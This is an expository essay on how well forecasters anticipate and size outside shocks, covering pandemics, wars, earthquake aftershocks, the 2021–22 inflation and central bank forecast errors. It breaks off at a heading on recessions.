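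A single curve fitted the intensities of all these diseases, so Marani and colleagues assumed that it had stayed the same throughout. The number of epidemics per year had varied ninefold, so they let that number change. If there are *n* epidemics in a year and each has a chance *H* of reaching a certain intensity, the chance that at least one reaches it is

1 − (1 − *H*)^*n*

They averaged this over each twenty-year period. On their curve, just over one epidemic in 300 is as intense as the 1918 influenza. At the rate of epidemics recorded between 2000 and 2019, such a pandemic should occur about once every 400 years. In 1918, when epidemics were more frequent, the figure was once every 91 years.

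Their 95% range for the current figure, 332 to 489 years, looks too narrow. It comes from randomly raising or lowering each historical observation by up to half, so it accounts for errors in old records but not for the uncertainty that comes from having few recent epidemics. Their results imply only about 14 epidemics between 2000 and 2019, and chance variation in a count that small would by itself give a range of about 240 to 730 years.

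Marani and colleagues also estimate a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. They assume a pandemic eight times as deadly as COVID-19 had been when they wrote, to allow for what might have happened without lockdowns and other measures, and expect one every 209 years. At the death rate they actually observed, they expect one every 59 years, which by the same formula implies a lifetime chance of 82%. If new diseases began to emerge three times as often, which they consider possible as people change the environment, the 38% chance would rise to 76%.

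The rate also depends on what counts as one epidemic. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* reports 1,185 epidemics worldwide from 1990 to 2019, about 40 a year, and finds that they became more frequent in many poorer countries. Marani and colleagues count fewer than one a year for roughly the same period, partly because they treat overlapping outbreaks of a disease as one epidemic, even when the outbreaks are in different places. An insurer covering one country's hospitals might prefer the larger count, but it provides little information about the next pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza.

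### Wars

In the 1940s, Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the statistical study of war, suggested that wars begin at a constant rate, as in a Poisson process. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tested this idea on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the gaps between wars were statistically indistinguishable from those a constant-rate process would produce. That is about one war every two years. At that rate, the chance that at least one begins somewhere in the world is about 41% in a given year and 93% in five years.

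This does not prove that the rate stayed the same, because 95 wars are too few to reveal moderate changes. If 40 had begun in the first half of the period and 55 in the second, a standard test would not have found a significant difference. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) studied interstate conflicts between 1815 and 2014, allowed for a different rate in each of five eras, and also concluded that the onsets follow a Poisson process. Both results are compatible with a rate that drifts slowly.

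A worldwide rate of war is of little use to someone worried about a particular border. The world has more than 18,000 pairs of countries, and most of them are very unlikely to fight. Distinguishing the pairs that are more likely to fight requires information about what causes wars.

### Bringing the causes of war into the model

A war comes from outside an economic model, but a political scientist can study a larger system that includes governments, armed groups and their disputes. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala, tries to forecast armed conflict every month. Its predictors have included past conflicts, protests, geography, economic conditions and political institutions.

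*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares the 2020 version of VIEWS with a "no change" forecast, which assumes that each place will stay as it is. The forecasts cover squares of land about 55 kilometres wide in Africa, month by month for three years. VIEWS was much better at ranking places by their danger of fighting that involves a state, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.62 for "no change".

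The probabilities from VIEWS were less impressive. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. VIEWS scored 0.0046, about a third lower than the 0.007 for "no change". But "no change" is easy to beat on this measure because it always gives 0% or 100%. Only about 0.5% of the squares had violence in a given month, and a forecast that gave every square a 0.5% chance every month would have scored about 0.005. The VIEWS score is something like 8% lower than that, though rounding makes this figure rough.

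It is also unclear how much information about causes improves forecasts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* introduces HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the history of violence. Its average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds for raising one, was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for VIEWS and 0.13 for a forecast of "no change". HydraNet had a slightly lower AUC than VIEWS and a worse Brier score, so neither system was clearly better, although VIEWS used far more information. HydraNet's average precision also fell from about 0.6 at the start of the three years to below 0.25 at the end.

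*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) explains why current forecasting systems are much better at finding places at risk of war than at predicting when fighting will break out. Causes such as poverty change slowly, so they can show where war is more likely but not in which month it will start. Often the only detailed data that change quickly are the records of violence itself.

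New wars are the hardest to predict. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) points out that a system that relies only on past violence cannot forecast war in a region that has recently been peaceful. It adds that training a system to make small errors does little to reward predicting a new war. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of a war that would kill 1,000 people a month. A forecast of zero deaths will be off by 50 on average, and a forecast of 1,000 will be off by 950. The system will learn to predict peace, and its forecast will not tell a government about the 5% risk.

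For this reason, the VIEWS researchers organised a contest in which teams had to give a probability distribution for the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports how well several simple baselines would have done in earlier years. The table gives their average error per country per month. The error measure compares the whole distribution with the outcome. For a forecast of a single number, it is the difference between the predicted and actual number of deaths.

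| Year | Always zero | Last month in the data | Country's own last 12 months | All countries, last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | 120.3 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |

Using a country's own last twelve months as the forecast reduced the error by 43% from 2018 to 2020, compared with always predicting zero, but by only 4% from 2021 to 2023. The later period included the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, which produced nine of the ten largest errors for the "always zero" forecast. The very large error in the "last month" column for 2023 probably comes from Ethiopia, where fighting was very heavy in October 2022, the last month of data, and stopped in November.

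The last column shows how much pooling worsens the forecasts. Hegre and colleagues expect this baseline to be well calibrated for the world as a whole but very poor for individual countries. It does barely better than always predicting zero.

Sophisticated models have had trouble beating these baselines. In an earlier VIEWS contest, most entries did worse than a forecast of no change in deaths. The new contest attracted 24 entries from 13 teams, some using news reports and the latest kinds of neural network. The entries forecast July 2024 to June 2025 in advance. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that as of February 2025 the leader for both countries and smaller areas was "Conflictology", the baseline that uses the last twelve months. A few months of results are not enough to settle whether the models can beat the baselines. In tests on 2018–2023, the entry by Mittermaier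 and colleagues consistently beat baselines of this kind, though by small margins.

Including the causes of war in forecasts has made war somewhat more predictable, mainly by showing where existing wars will continue. It has helped less in predicting the outbreak of war in a peaceful place, which is what economists usually mean by an outside shock. ReliefWeb (2025) lists ten places where VIEWS projected between 1,200 and 28,300 deaths in 2026. Iran, where a war with the United States began at the end of February, was not among them.

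### Forecasting sudden political events

People had nevertheless been thinking about that war. On 2 January, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026) opened a question about whether American forces would strike Iran before 26 December. The question's background note mentioned the American strikes of June 2025 and reports that Israel was considering new ones. Anyone could therefore have used public information to give the event a probability about eight weeks beforehand.

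Some forecasters did well. *Notes on Iran* (VICO, 2026) reports that VICO's model had been above 75% for two weeks by 27 February, when Polymarket's odds went back above 50%. But VICO is a forecasting business that chose this example after the event. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) makes the same objection to Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous for predicting the war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Most of Jiang's hundreds of predictions are unresolved or wrong.

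Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama who now advises on geopolitics, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks published over a decade by banks, risk consultancies and other institutions. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets. This is a poor record for documents that investors use, but it does not show how foreseeable the events were. The outlooks gave no odds, so an institution that privately and correctly put the chance of a war at 10% would usually have scored nothing.

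Tournaments avoid both problems, because they record every forecast and forecasters give probabilities. One series, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, compares professional forecasters with AI systems, and in spring 2026 it had 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is small enough that it could easily be chance. However, the questions are not specifically about sudden events, and the scores compare the two groups without measuring how good either was.

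Testing whether forecasters give unlikely events accurate probabilities would take a very large tournament. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 2% chance, but 4% of them happen. Detecting this error reliably would take roughly 500 independent questions about such events, more than Metaculus scored on all subjects that spring. AI systems can answer that many questions more cheaply than people can, so they may be the first forecasters with a long enough record.

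### Changing rates and events without precedent

Forecasters who estimate rates from history assume that the past rate still applies, and it may not. If the annual rate of some disaster doubled from 2% to 4% twenty years ago, the record of the past century would suggest about 2.4%, which is too low. Using only the last twenty years would avoid this bias but leave almost no data, with a 45% chance of no disaster in that period.

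Marani and colleagues partly address this by estimating the current rate from recent epidemics of every size, because small epidemics are common enough to show whether the rate is changing. They use four centuries of data to estimate what share of epidemics become extreme. This method works if small and extreme epidemics become more or less frequent together. If doctors only got better at detecting small outbreaks, the estimated chance of an extreme epidemic would rise even though the actual chance had not. Marani and colleagues think changes in monitoring mainly affect the older part of their record.

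A rate is harder to estimate when the event has never happened, but the number of years without it still gives an upper limit. If something has not happened in *n* years, and its rate was constant, then that rate is below about 3/*n* a year at 95% confidence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the upper limit is about 3.7% a year, though a rate of 0.003% would also fit the record.

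A forecaster can narrow the estimate by dividing the path to the event into steps, some of which have happened before. If serious crises between nuclear powers happen once a decade, and one in fifty leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, the rate is 0.2% a year. Historians can count the crises, although they may disagree about which were serious. The one-in-fifty figure is a judgement, and if the true figure were one in ten, the rate would be five times as high.

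## How large a shock will be and how long it will last

Someone who knows how often earthquakes happen still knows little about how much harm the next one will do. On 12 January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. Less than seven weeks later an earthquake of magnitude 8.8, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed around 500 in Chile. The Chilean earthquake was centred offshore and further from the capital, and Chile also had much stronger buildings. How long the harm will last is also hard to predict from the earthquake itself. The ground in Haiti shook for less than a minute, but many people were still living in camps years later.

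It therefore helps to separate the trigger from its effect.

| | Before the shock | After it has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the trigger | Odds of each size, from past events | Known within minutes for an earthquake, but a war can keep growing |
| Size of the effect | A range that depends on the state of the system | A narrower range as reports of damage arrive |
| Duration of the trigger | Odds from past episodes | Revised odds, given how long it has lasted |
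| Duration of the effect | The usual response of similar systems | A response fitted to the early data |

### Heavy-tailed sizes

Many kinds of shock are usually small but occasionally enormous. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of shocks larger than *x* is 1/*x*^*a*, where the smallest possible size is 1 and *a* is the tail exponent. If *a* is 1.5, the median shock is 1.6, the mean is 3, and one shock in a hundred is larger than about 22. The variance is infinite. The variance measured in any actual record is finite, but it tends to grow as the record gets longer, because a shock far larger than all the others eventually arrives.

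In this example, four shocks in five are smaller than the mean, and the largest 1% cause 22% of the damage. Past averages are therefore misleading. A record of 20 shocks has an 82% chance of containing none from the top 1%, and such records average about 2.4, a fifth below the true mean. A shock from the top 1% has an expected size of 65. Adding one that size to the record would raise the average from 2.4 to 5.3, and the forecaster would then overestimate the risk.

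The exponent is also hard to estimate. With 20 shocks and an estimate of 1.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2. The mean is below 2 if the exponent is 2.2, and infinite if the exponent is 1 or less.

Wars seem to have even heavier tails. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* fitted a power law to the 51 interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its scaling parameter of 1.53 corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.53 as defined here, which would make the average number of deaths per war infinite. The world's finite population limits the real average, but that average still depends mostly on wars as large as the worst on record or larger. If the odds have not changed, the chance of at least one war in a century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43%.

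A quiet period is weak evidence that these odds have improved. Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. But 62% of histories simulated with constant odds contained a 64-year stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

The size of a war is hard to forecast even after the war has begun. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to compare how much initial intensity, duration and escalation contributed to the size of wars. It concluded that escalation mattered most. From one year to the next, a war had about a 10% chance of becoming twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. Decreases of the same proportions were about equally likely, except that civil wars with more than about 500 deaths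 a year tended to become less intense.

When Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars in four large countries, most of the forecasts fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. A forecast that wide could help a relief agency compare risks, but it would be too imprecise for deciding how many hospitals to build.

### The same trigger in a fragile system

The size of a shock's effect depends partly on conditions inside the system, which people can often measure beforehand. In Danielsson's example, a bank that had borrowed $800 and held $1,000 of securities had to sell some of them after bad news lowered their price from $10 to $9, and its selling lowered the price further. The table shows how the result changes if the bank has borrowed more or less.

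| Amount borrowed | Assets as a multiple of capital | Fall from the news | Further fall from the bank's selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2 | $1.00 | $0.11 |
| $800 | 5 | $1.00 | $0.51 |
| $875 | 8 | $1.00 | $0.82 |

The news is identical in every row. An analyst who did not expect it could still have worked out from the banks' accounts that the third bank would make the effects of any bad news much worse.

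The theory of self-exciting events leads to a similar conclusion. The same push has five times the total effect when the branching ratio *n* is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. In Sornette's version, the slow phase of the recovery also lasts longer when *n* is higher, so the effects on a fragile system should be both larger and longer-lasting.

These conditions are harder to measure in a real market than in an example. An analyst could not tell from the bank's accounts how far prices would fall if every bank sold at once, and researchers disagree about how close *n* is to 1 in real markets. But an analyst can rank two banks by their debts, or two cities by the strength of their buildings, without exact figures. Such a ranking is a forecast about an outside shock, and the analyst can make it without foreseeing the shock.

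### How quickly effects fade

If θ is 0.3, the theory predicts that excess activity falls as 1/*t*^0.7 after an outside shock and more slowly, as 1/*t*^0.4, after a peak that arises from within, so the relative difference between them grows with time.

| Time since the shock | Excess after an outside shock | Excess after a peak from within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 100% | 100% |
| 10 units | 20% | 40% |
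| 100 units | 4% | 16% |

Activity takes about 27 time units to fall to a tenth of its initial value after an outside shock, and about 316 after a peak that arises from within the system. A forecaster who mistook one kind for the other would misjudge the level of activity by a factor of two after ten time units and by a factor of four after a hundred.

These declines also follow power laws, so the proportion lost each day shrinks over time. If activity has fallen to 20% by the tenth day, a forecaster who assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same proportion every day would predict practically zero for the hundredth day, but the power law gives 4%. The total excess between the tenth day and the hundredth is about as large as that of the first ten days, even though daily activity is much lower.

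The curves Marcaccioli and colleagues fitted to jumps in American shares come close to these figures. The researchers also found that volatility was lower two hours after a jump with news than two hours before it. One explanation is that the news resolves something traders had been unsure about, whereas a jump without news leaves them wondering what caused it. These results are averages over many jumps, so they are a poor guide to any single one.

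### Aftershocks

Seismologists have the most thoroughly tested forecasts of what follows a shock. In the 1890s Fusakichi Omori noticed that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake. The modern version of his law is

rate(*t*) = *K* / (*t* + *c*)^*p*

where *K* depends on the earthquake, *c* is a short delay and *p* is usually close to 1. If *p* is exactly 1 and *c* is very small, we should expect as many aftershocks between the tenth day and the hundredth as between the first and the tenth. This is why, as the USGS explains to the public, forecasts for longer periods have larger totals even though the rate is falling.

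A 1989 model by Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones combines this law with the fact that small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. Its main weakness, according to *Modeling the Asymptotic Behavior of Higher-Order Aftershocks with Deep Learning* (2024), is that it includes only aftershocks triggered directly by the main earthquake. In the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, every aftershock can trigger more. ETAS is a self-exciting process like the one for book sales, except that larger earthquakes trigger more events. In a version fitted to Mexico, each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the average number of direct aftershocks by nearly four.

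The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) issues an aftershock forecast about 20 minutes after most American earthquakes above magnitude 5, then updates it 75 times over the first year, according to its paper *An interactive viewer to improve operational aftershock forecasts*. *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Hardebeck and Schneider, 2025) describes a new system that starts with typical values from past sequences in similar regions and adjusts them as aftershocks arrive. The system gives a range for the number of aftershocks in the next day, week, month and year.

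The aftershock forecasts for a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in Puerto Rico in January 2020 are a fair test because the USGS published them in advance. *A Three-Year Update on the Performance of the USGS Aftershock Forecasts* (van der Elst, Hardebeck and Michael, 2023) found that close to 95% of the observed aftershock counts fell within the 95% ranges. The share of large aftershocks declined over the three years, but the model only partly captured this. An earlier study of the same sequence, *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey public aftershock forecast* (van der Elst, Hardebeck and colleagues, 2022), compared models after the event and found that ETAS performed substantially better than the Reasenberg and Jones model.

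A forecast range can contain the outcome 95% of the time and still be too wide to be useful. *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Schneider, Barall and colleagues, 2025) used simulated sequences to test whether early aftershocks help to narrow the range. Forecasts adjusted to the sequence in progress were more accurate and had narrower ranges than those that kept the typical values, but they tended to underestimate more. These results are preliminary, and real sequences may be less orderly than simulated ones.

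A larger test in California had mixed results. Between 2007 and 2018, computers automatically ran 27 models to forecast the next day's earthquakes. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* compared their forecasts with the 597 earthquakes that followed. About 95% of the models were consistent with the earthquakes' magnitudes and two-thirds with their locations, but only about a quarter with their number.

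In *Pooling ETAS triggering parameters across subduction margins*, Mansilla Sánchez and Mansilla Corona (2026) tested ETAS against a constant-rate model on 101 Mexican earthquakes from 2022 to 2026. ETAS gained 1.45 bits per earthquake, which means the likelihood it gave each one was about 2.7 times as high on average. But the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 2.75 bits, and 90% of the gain came from two clusters. ETAS has a large advantage once a big earthquake has started a sequence, but little advantage the rest of the time.

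Mansilla Sánchez and Mansilla Corona also found that seismologists can know a good deal about the response to a shock before it happens. They replaced the Mexican triggering parameters with those from seven other regions where one plate slides beneath another, such as Japan and Chile. Six of the seven sets scored within about 0.1 bits per earthquake of the Mexican set. Forecasters can therefore rely mostly on parameters from elsewhere when a region has few recorded sequences, although the researchers warn that this does not prove the regions behave identically.

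### Economic responses

Economists call the average course of a variable after a shock an impulse response. At a horizon of *h* months it is

response(*h*) = E[*y*(*t* + *h*) | shock at *t*] − E[*y*(*t* + *h*) | no shock at *t*]

The older way to estimate how long a shock will last is to fit a model of how the economy moves from one month to the next and run it forwards. If the model estimates that 90% of a variable's deviation remains each month, it forecasts that 28% will remain after a year. If the true monthly rate is 80%, only 7% will remain, so a modest error in the monthly rate makes the one-year forecast about four times too high.

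In 2005 Òscar Jordà proposed a more direct method, called local projections. The economist runs a separate regression for each horizon:

*y*(*t* + *h*) = *a*(*h*) + *b*(*h*) × shock(*t*) + controls + error

Here *b*(12) is the estimated effect after twelve months, calculated without using *b*(1). This avoids compounding errors from month to month, but the estimates are usually less precise and can jump from one horizon to the next. When both methods use enough past data, they estimate the same responses, so choosing between them is mostly a trade-off between bias and noise.

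Local projections can also account for fragility. An economist can add a term that multiplies the shock by, say, household debt at the time, so that the estimated effect of the same rise in oil prices can be larger when households owe more. This difference is hard to estimate because forty years of data contain 480 months but only a handful of large oil shocks, and even fewer when debt was high. The estimates therefore rely mostly on small shocks, and a shock ten times as large may have more than ten times the effect.

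An economy's response to the same kind of shock can also change over the decades. Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí found that oil shocks affected American prices and output less in the 2000s than in the 1970s, so a forecaster who relied on the 1970s would have expected too much damage. The two economists suggested that the effects were smaller because the economy used less oil for its size, wages had become more flexible and central banks had become more credible.

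### Triggers that last

An impulse response describes the effect of a single shock, but a war or a blockade adds new shocks for as long as it lasts. Suppose a blockade adds one point to a price index each month, and 80% of any increase carries over to the next month. The index will be 2.4 points higher after three months and 4.7 points higher after twelve. A forecaster who knew the monthly response exactly would still need to know how long the blockade would last to choose between these figures. Oil importers had this problem when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026.

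If the hazard of ending is constant, how long an episode has already lasted doesn't affect how much longer it should be expected to last. A blockade with a 5% chance of ending each month will last another 20 months on average, whether it began last week or three years ago. If the hazard falls with time, the longer an episode has lasted, the longer it should be expected to continue. For example, if durations follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, a war that has lasted ten weeks will last 30 weeks in total on average, and one that has lasted ten months will last 30 months.

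The hazard can appear to fall even if no individual episode becomes harder to end. Suppose half of all blockades have a 50% chance of ending each month and the other half have a 5% chance, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. The average chance of ending is 27.5% in the first month. After six months, almost all the blockades still in place are those with a 5% chance, so the average is about 6%, and the expected time remaining has risen from 11 months to nearly 20. The reason for the fall doesn't matter to a forecaster, but it does to a mediator, who would have a strong reason to hurry if wars became harder to end with time, but less reason if some had been hard to end from the beginning.

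Data on wars clearly favour a falling hazard. In freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026), wars between states from 1823 to 2003 had a median duration of 139 days and a mean of 408. A constant hazard with that median would give a mean of only about 200 days. The analysis also used these data to forecast the length of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which had by then lasted 74 days, counting the blockade that continued through a partly observed ceasefire. Past wars that reached 74 days had a median total length of 261 days, so the median time remaining had risen from 139 days at the start to 187. The 80% interval for the total length ran from 95 days to 1,752, so duration alone gives only a rough forecast.

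*How Does It End?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that 26% of wars between states since 1946 ended within a month and another 25% within a year. If the remaining wars had kept ending at the first month's rate, 97% would have ended within a year. In its data, wars that lasted longer than a year went on for over a decade on average, but that figure includes long periods of sporadic clashes. Other datasets, which count only sustained fighting, contain hardly any wars between states that long.

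Civil wars show the same pattern more strongly. From 264 civil wars that ended between 1946 and 2008, Clauset and colleagues estimated that wars ended at a rate of about 0.57 a year during their first four years and 0.09 a year afterwards. At the later rate, a war that has reached its fifth year will last about eleven more years on average. They left out 35 ongoing conflicts, many of them presumably long, so the true later rate may be even lower.

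In *The onset of peace*, Smith and Tasiran (2012) studied 431 periods of armed conflict of all kinds and also found that the chance of peace was fairly high at first and then dropped quickly. They tested whether unmeasured differences between conflicts could explain this, as in the blockade example, and found no significant sign of them. Such differences are hard to detect, so this is only weak evidence that wars actually become harder to end the longer they last. Wars between states ended sooner than civil wars, and conflicts in Europe ended sooner than those in Asia, so a forecaster can use these differences to improve on the general odds as soon as a war begins.

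### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 economists knew that a shock had happened, but many misjudged how long its effects would last. American consumer prices were 5.4% higher in June 2021 than a year earlier, and used cars cost 45% more. Federal Reserve officials attributed much of the inflation to shortages as the economy reopened, and expected it to be temporary. The table gives their median forecasts of the change in a related price index from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next.

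| Date of forecast | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Outcome | Nearly 6% | Nearly 6% |

Between March and December, the officials raised their forecast for 2021 by 2.9 points but their forecast for 2022 by only 0.6. They were treating about four-fifths of each surprise as if it would be gone within a year. They kept doing this after several surprises in the same direction, although each one was evidence that the effects were lasting longer than they had thought.

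Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a new shock that raised energy and food prices, and it explains some of the error for that year. It explains more of the error in Europe. In December 2021 the European Central Bank forecast that euro area inflation would be 3.2% in 2022, and it was 8.4%. But American consumer price inflation had already reached 7% in December 2021, before the invasion.

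According to the supply explanation, disruptions to supply lasted longer than forecasters expected. A single shortage that raises prices by 5% adds to inflation for only a year, even if prices never come back down. But several disruptions followed one another: new waves of COVID-19 closed factories and ports, a lack of computer chips held back car production, and then energy prices rose. In a 2023 study, Ben Bernanke and Blanchard attributed most of the early surge to energy, food and shortages, and found that the tight labour market contributed little at first and more later.

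According to the demand explanation, forecasters underestimated the effect of stimulus that governments had announced. The United States approved $1.9 trillion of spending in March 2021, soon after another package of about $900 billion. In February the economist Lawrence Summers had warned that the new spending would be at least three times the gap between what the economy was producing and what it could produce. Households saved much of the money, so they could keep spending after the payments stopped. The shock is hard to describe as a simple fall in supply, because in the spring of 2021 Americans were buying about 15% more goods than before the pandemic, and the port of Los Angeles handled a record number of containers that year.

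Inflation fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% a year later, while unemployment was 3.6% in both months, which gives some support to the supply explanation. Summers had said that bringing inflation down would take years of much higher unemployment. Supporters of the demand explanation can answer that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5%, and that employers cut vacancies instead of jobs. The two explanations are also compatible, because a shortage raises prices more when demand is strong. Adam Shapiro, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, estimated in 2022 that supply accounted for about half of the extra inflation and demand for about a third, with the rest unclear.

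The officials who called the inflation temporary were right that it would fall without a recession, but wrong by more than a year about when. Someone who instead forecast that each year's inflation would match the previous year's would have been almost exactly right about 2022, but would have forecast nearly 6% for 2023, when inflation was about 2.8%.

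## What forecasters do about shocks from outside

Central banks and finance ministries have to publish forecasts whether or not they can foresee the next shock. Most of them forecast what will happen if no new shock arrives, then work out afterwards how much of their error came from shocks rather than their own mistakes.

### Forecasting as if nothing new will happen

A very simple model of inflation might be

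inflation(*t*) = 1 + 0.5 × inflation(*t* − 1) + 0.1 × energy(*t*) + ε(*t*)

where energy(*t*) is the percentage rise in energy prices over the year and ε(*t*) is the net effect of everything else. An economist forecasting next year's inflation sets ε to zero, because nothing in the model makes a positive value likelier than a negative one. She also needs a figure for energy prices, which the model does not explain. She might take it from futures prices, at which traders are already agreeing to buy and sell next year's oil and gas. This is a conditioning assumption, a future path that a forecaster takes as given. If inflation is now 2% and she assumes that energy prices will stay the same, her forecast is 2%.

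Real forecasts follow the same steps with many more equations. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how the Bank makes its forecasts. Staff forecast the first two quarters with statistical models that extrapolate recent data. For the rest of the three-year forecast, they use COMPASS, a larger model of how households and firms behave, and adjust its results using other models and their own judgement. They take the future paths of commodity prices, energy prices and interest rates from financial markets, and assume that the government will carry out its announced tax and spending plans.

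Those market paths include the Bank's own interest rate. In August 2021 markets expected it to rise by 0.45 percentage points, but the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee went on to raise it by 5.15. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) recommends that a central bank use the path its model generates if it is unwilling to publish the path it expects. Assumptions about government policy also cause forecast errors. The Bank predicted too much unemployment after the pandemic began, partly because the government kept extending a job support scheme that the forecasts assumed would end sooner.

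The choice of assumption can affect a forecast more than anything in the model. In May 2026, traders in the futures market expected oil to become cheaper. The European Central Bank's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) used futures prices in its main forecast, but also calculated what would happen if oil and gas prices stayed where they were. Oil would then be 35% more expensive in 2027 than in the main forecast, and inflation would be one percentage point higher.

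This method also leaves out unlikely dangers. Since the early 2000s, the Bank of England's central forecast has been the most likely outcome instead of the average, so a 10% chance of a war that would add three percentage points to inflation does not change it.

### Splitting an error into its parts

Suppose that, in the example above, energy prices rise by 30% and inflation turns out to be 6%, four points above the forecast. With the true energy price in the equation, the forecast would have been 5%, so the wrong assumption accounts for three points of the error. The remaining point comes from other shocks or from faults in the equation.

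Bank of England staff did a calculation of this kind for their August 2021 forecast. They had predicted that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then decline. Instead, it averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The last row of the table shows the error that remains after subtracting the Bank's estimates.

| Source of the error | Approximate contribution |
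|---|---|
| Energy prices were higher than assumed | 4 points |
| Export prices around the world were higher than forecast | 1 point |
| Those export prices affected British inflation more than usual | 2 points |
| Everything else | 1 point |

In the third quarter of 2022, gas cost more than four times as much as the forecast had assumed. Higher interest rates had the opposite effect, so the other factors in the last row must have added more than one point.

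The ECB has reported similar results. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022), in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, attributed about three-quarters of the bank's inflation errors in 2021 and early 2022 to conditioning assumptions. Surprises in energy prices accounted for around 60% of its short-term inflation errors in 2025 and 70% in the first quarter of 2026, although energy makes up less than a tenth of what households buy.

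### Is "exogenous shock" an excuse?

A critic might say that forecasters can blame any error on a shock. In the simple model, ε is whatever the other terms don't explain, so a worse model has larger "shocks". In 2016 the economist Paul Romer mocked macroeconomists for explaining recessions with imaginary forces, which he compared to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought caused fire.

Rerunning the forecast with the true outside path is a good answer to this criticism, because it can show that the forecaster was at fault. If the old model gives roughly the right result with the true energy prices, the error came from the assumed prices, and otherwise it came from the model.

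The Bank's forecast of the 2022 peak does fairly well on this test, with two reservations. Staff obtained the four-point figure with a version of COMPASS they had improved after the episode, so it does not show what the 2021 model would have predicted. The two points from the unusually strong effect of export prices are an error about how the British economy responds to those prices, even though the prices came from abroad.

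The Bank of England's later forecasts did much worse. Between 2021 and 2025, inflation was on average nearly two points higher than the Bank had predicted two years ahead, and errors in its assumptions explain little of the gap. Energy prices fell further than staff had assumed in the forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, which should have made inflation lower than predicted. The Bank thinks that higher prices led workers to win higher wages, which raised prices again, and that there may also have been lasting changes in how people set wages and prices. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the errors, but argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly, because its successive large errors in the same direction contained enough information to estimate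 the new trend.

The test works best when the economy being forecast has little effect on the outside variable. British demand barely affects the world price of gas, but a forecaster of the whole world economy cannot treat the oil price as an outside variable, because faster growth raises the price of oil. If growth turned out higher than expected and pushed up the oil price, rerunning the forecast with that price would wrongly treat the increase as a harmful shock. A forecaster could also make almost any error disappear by putting in the true path of enough variables. If staff gave the model the true path of wages, for example, it would explain much more of the inflation after 2022, but the test would no longer show their error in forecasting wages. Forecasters should therefore choose the outside variables before they know the errors.

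Another check is to compare forecasters, since a shock affects all of them. The Bank's typical error for inflation one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 3.7 in 2022–2025. Over the whole decade, outside forecasters' one-year-ahead errors were about 10% larger than the Bank's, and those of a simple model that used only past inflation were about 20% larger. Two and three years ahead, there was almost no difference. The Bank concludes that much of the increase in error came from a more volatile economy. That is reasonable, but forecasters who share theories and assumptions can also make the same mistakes.

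### The record on recessions

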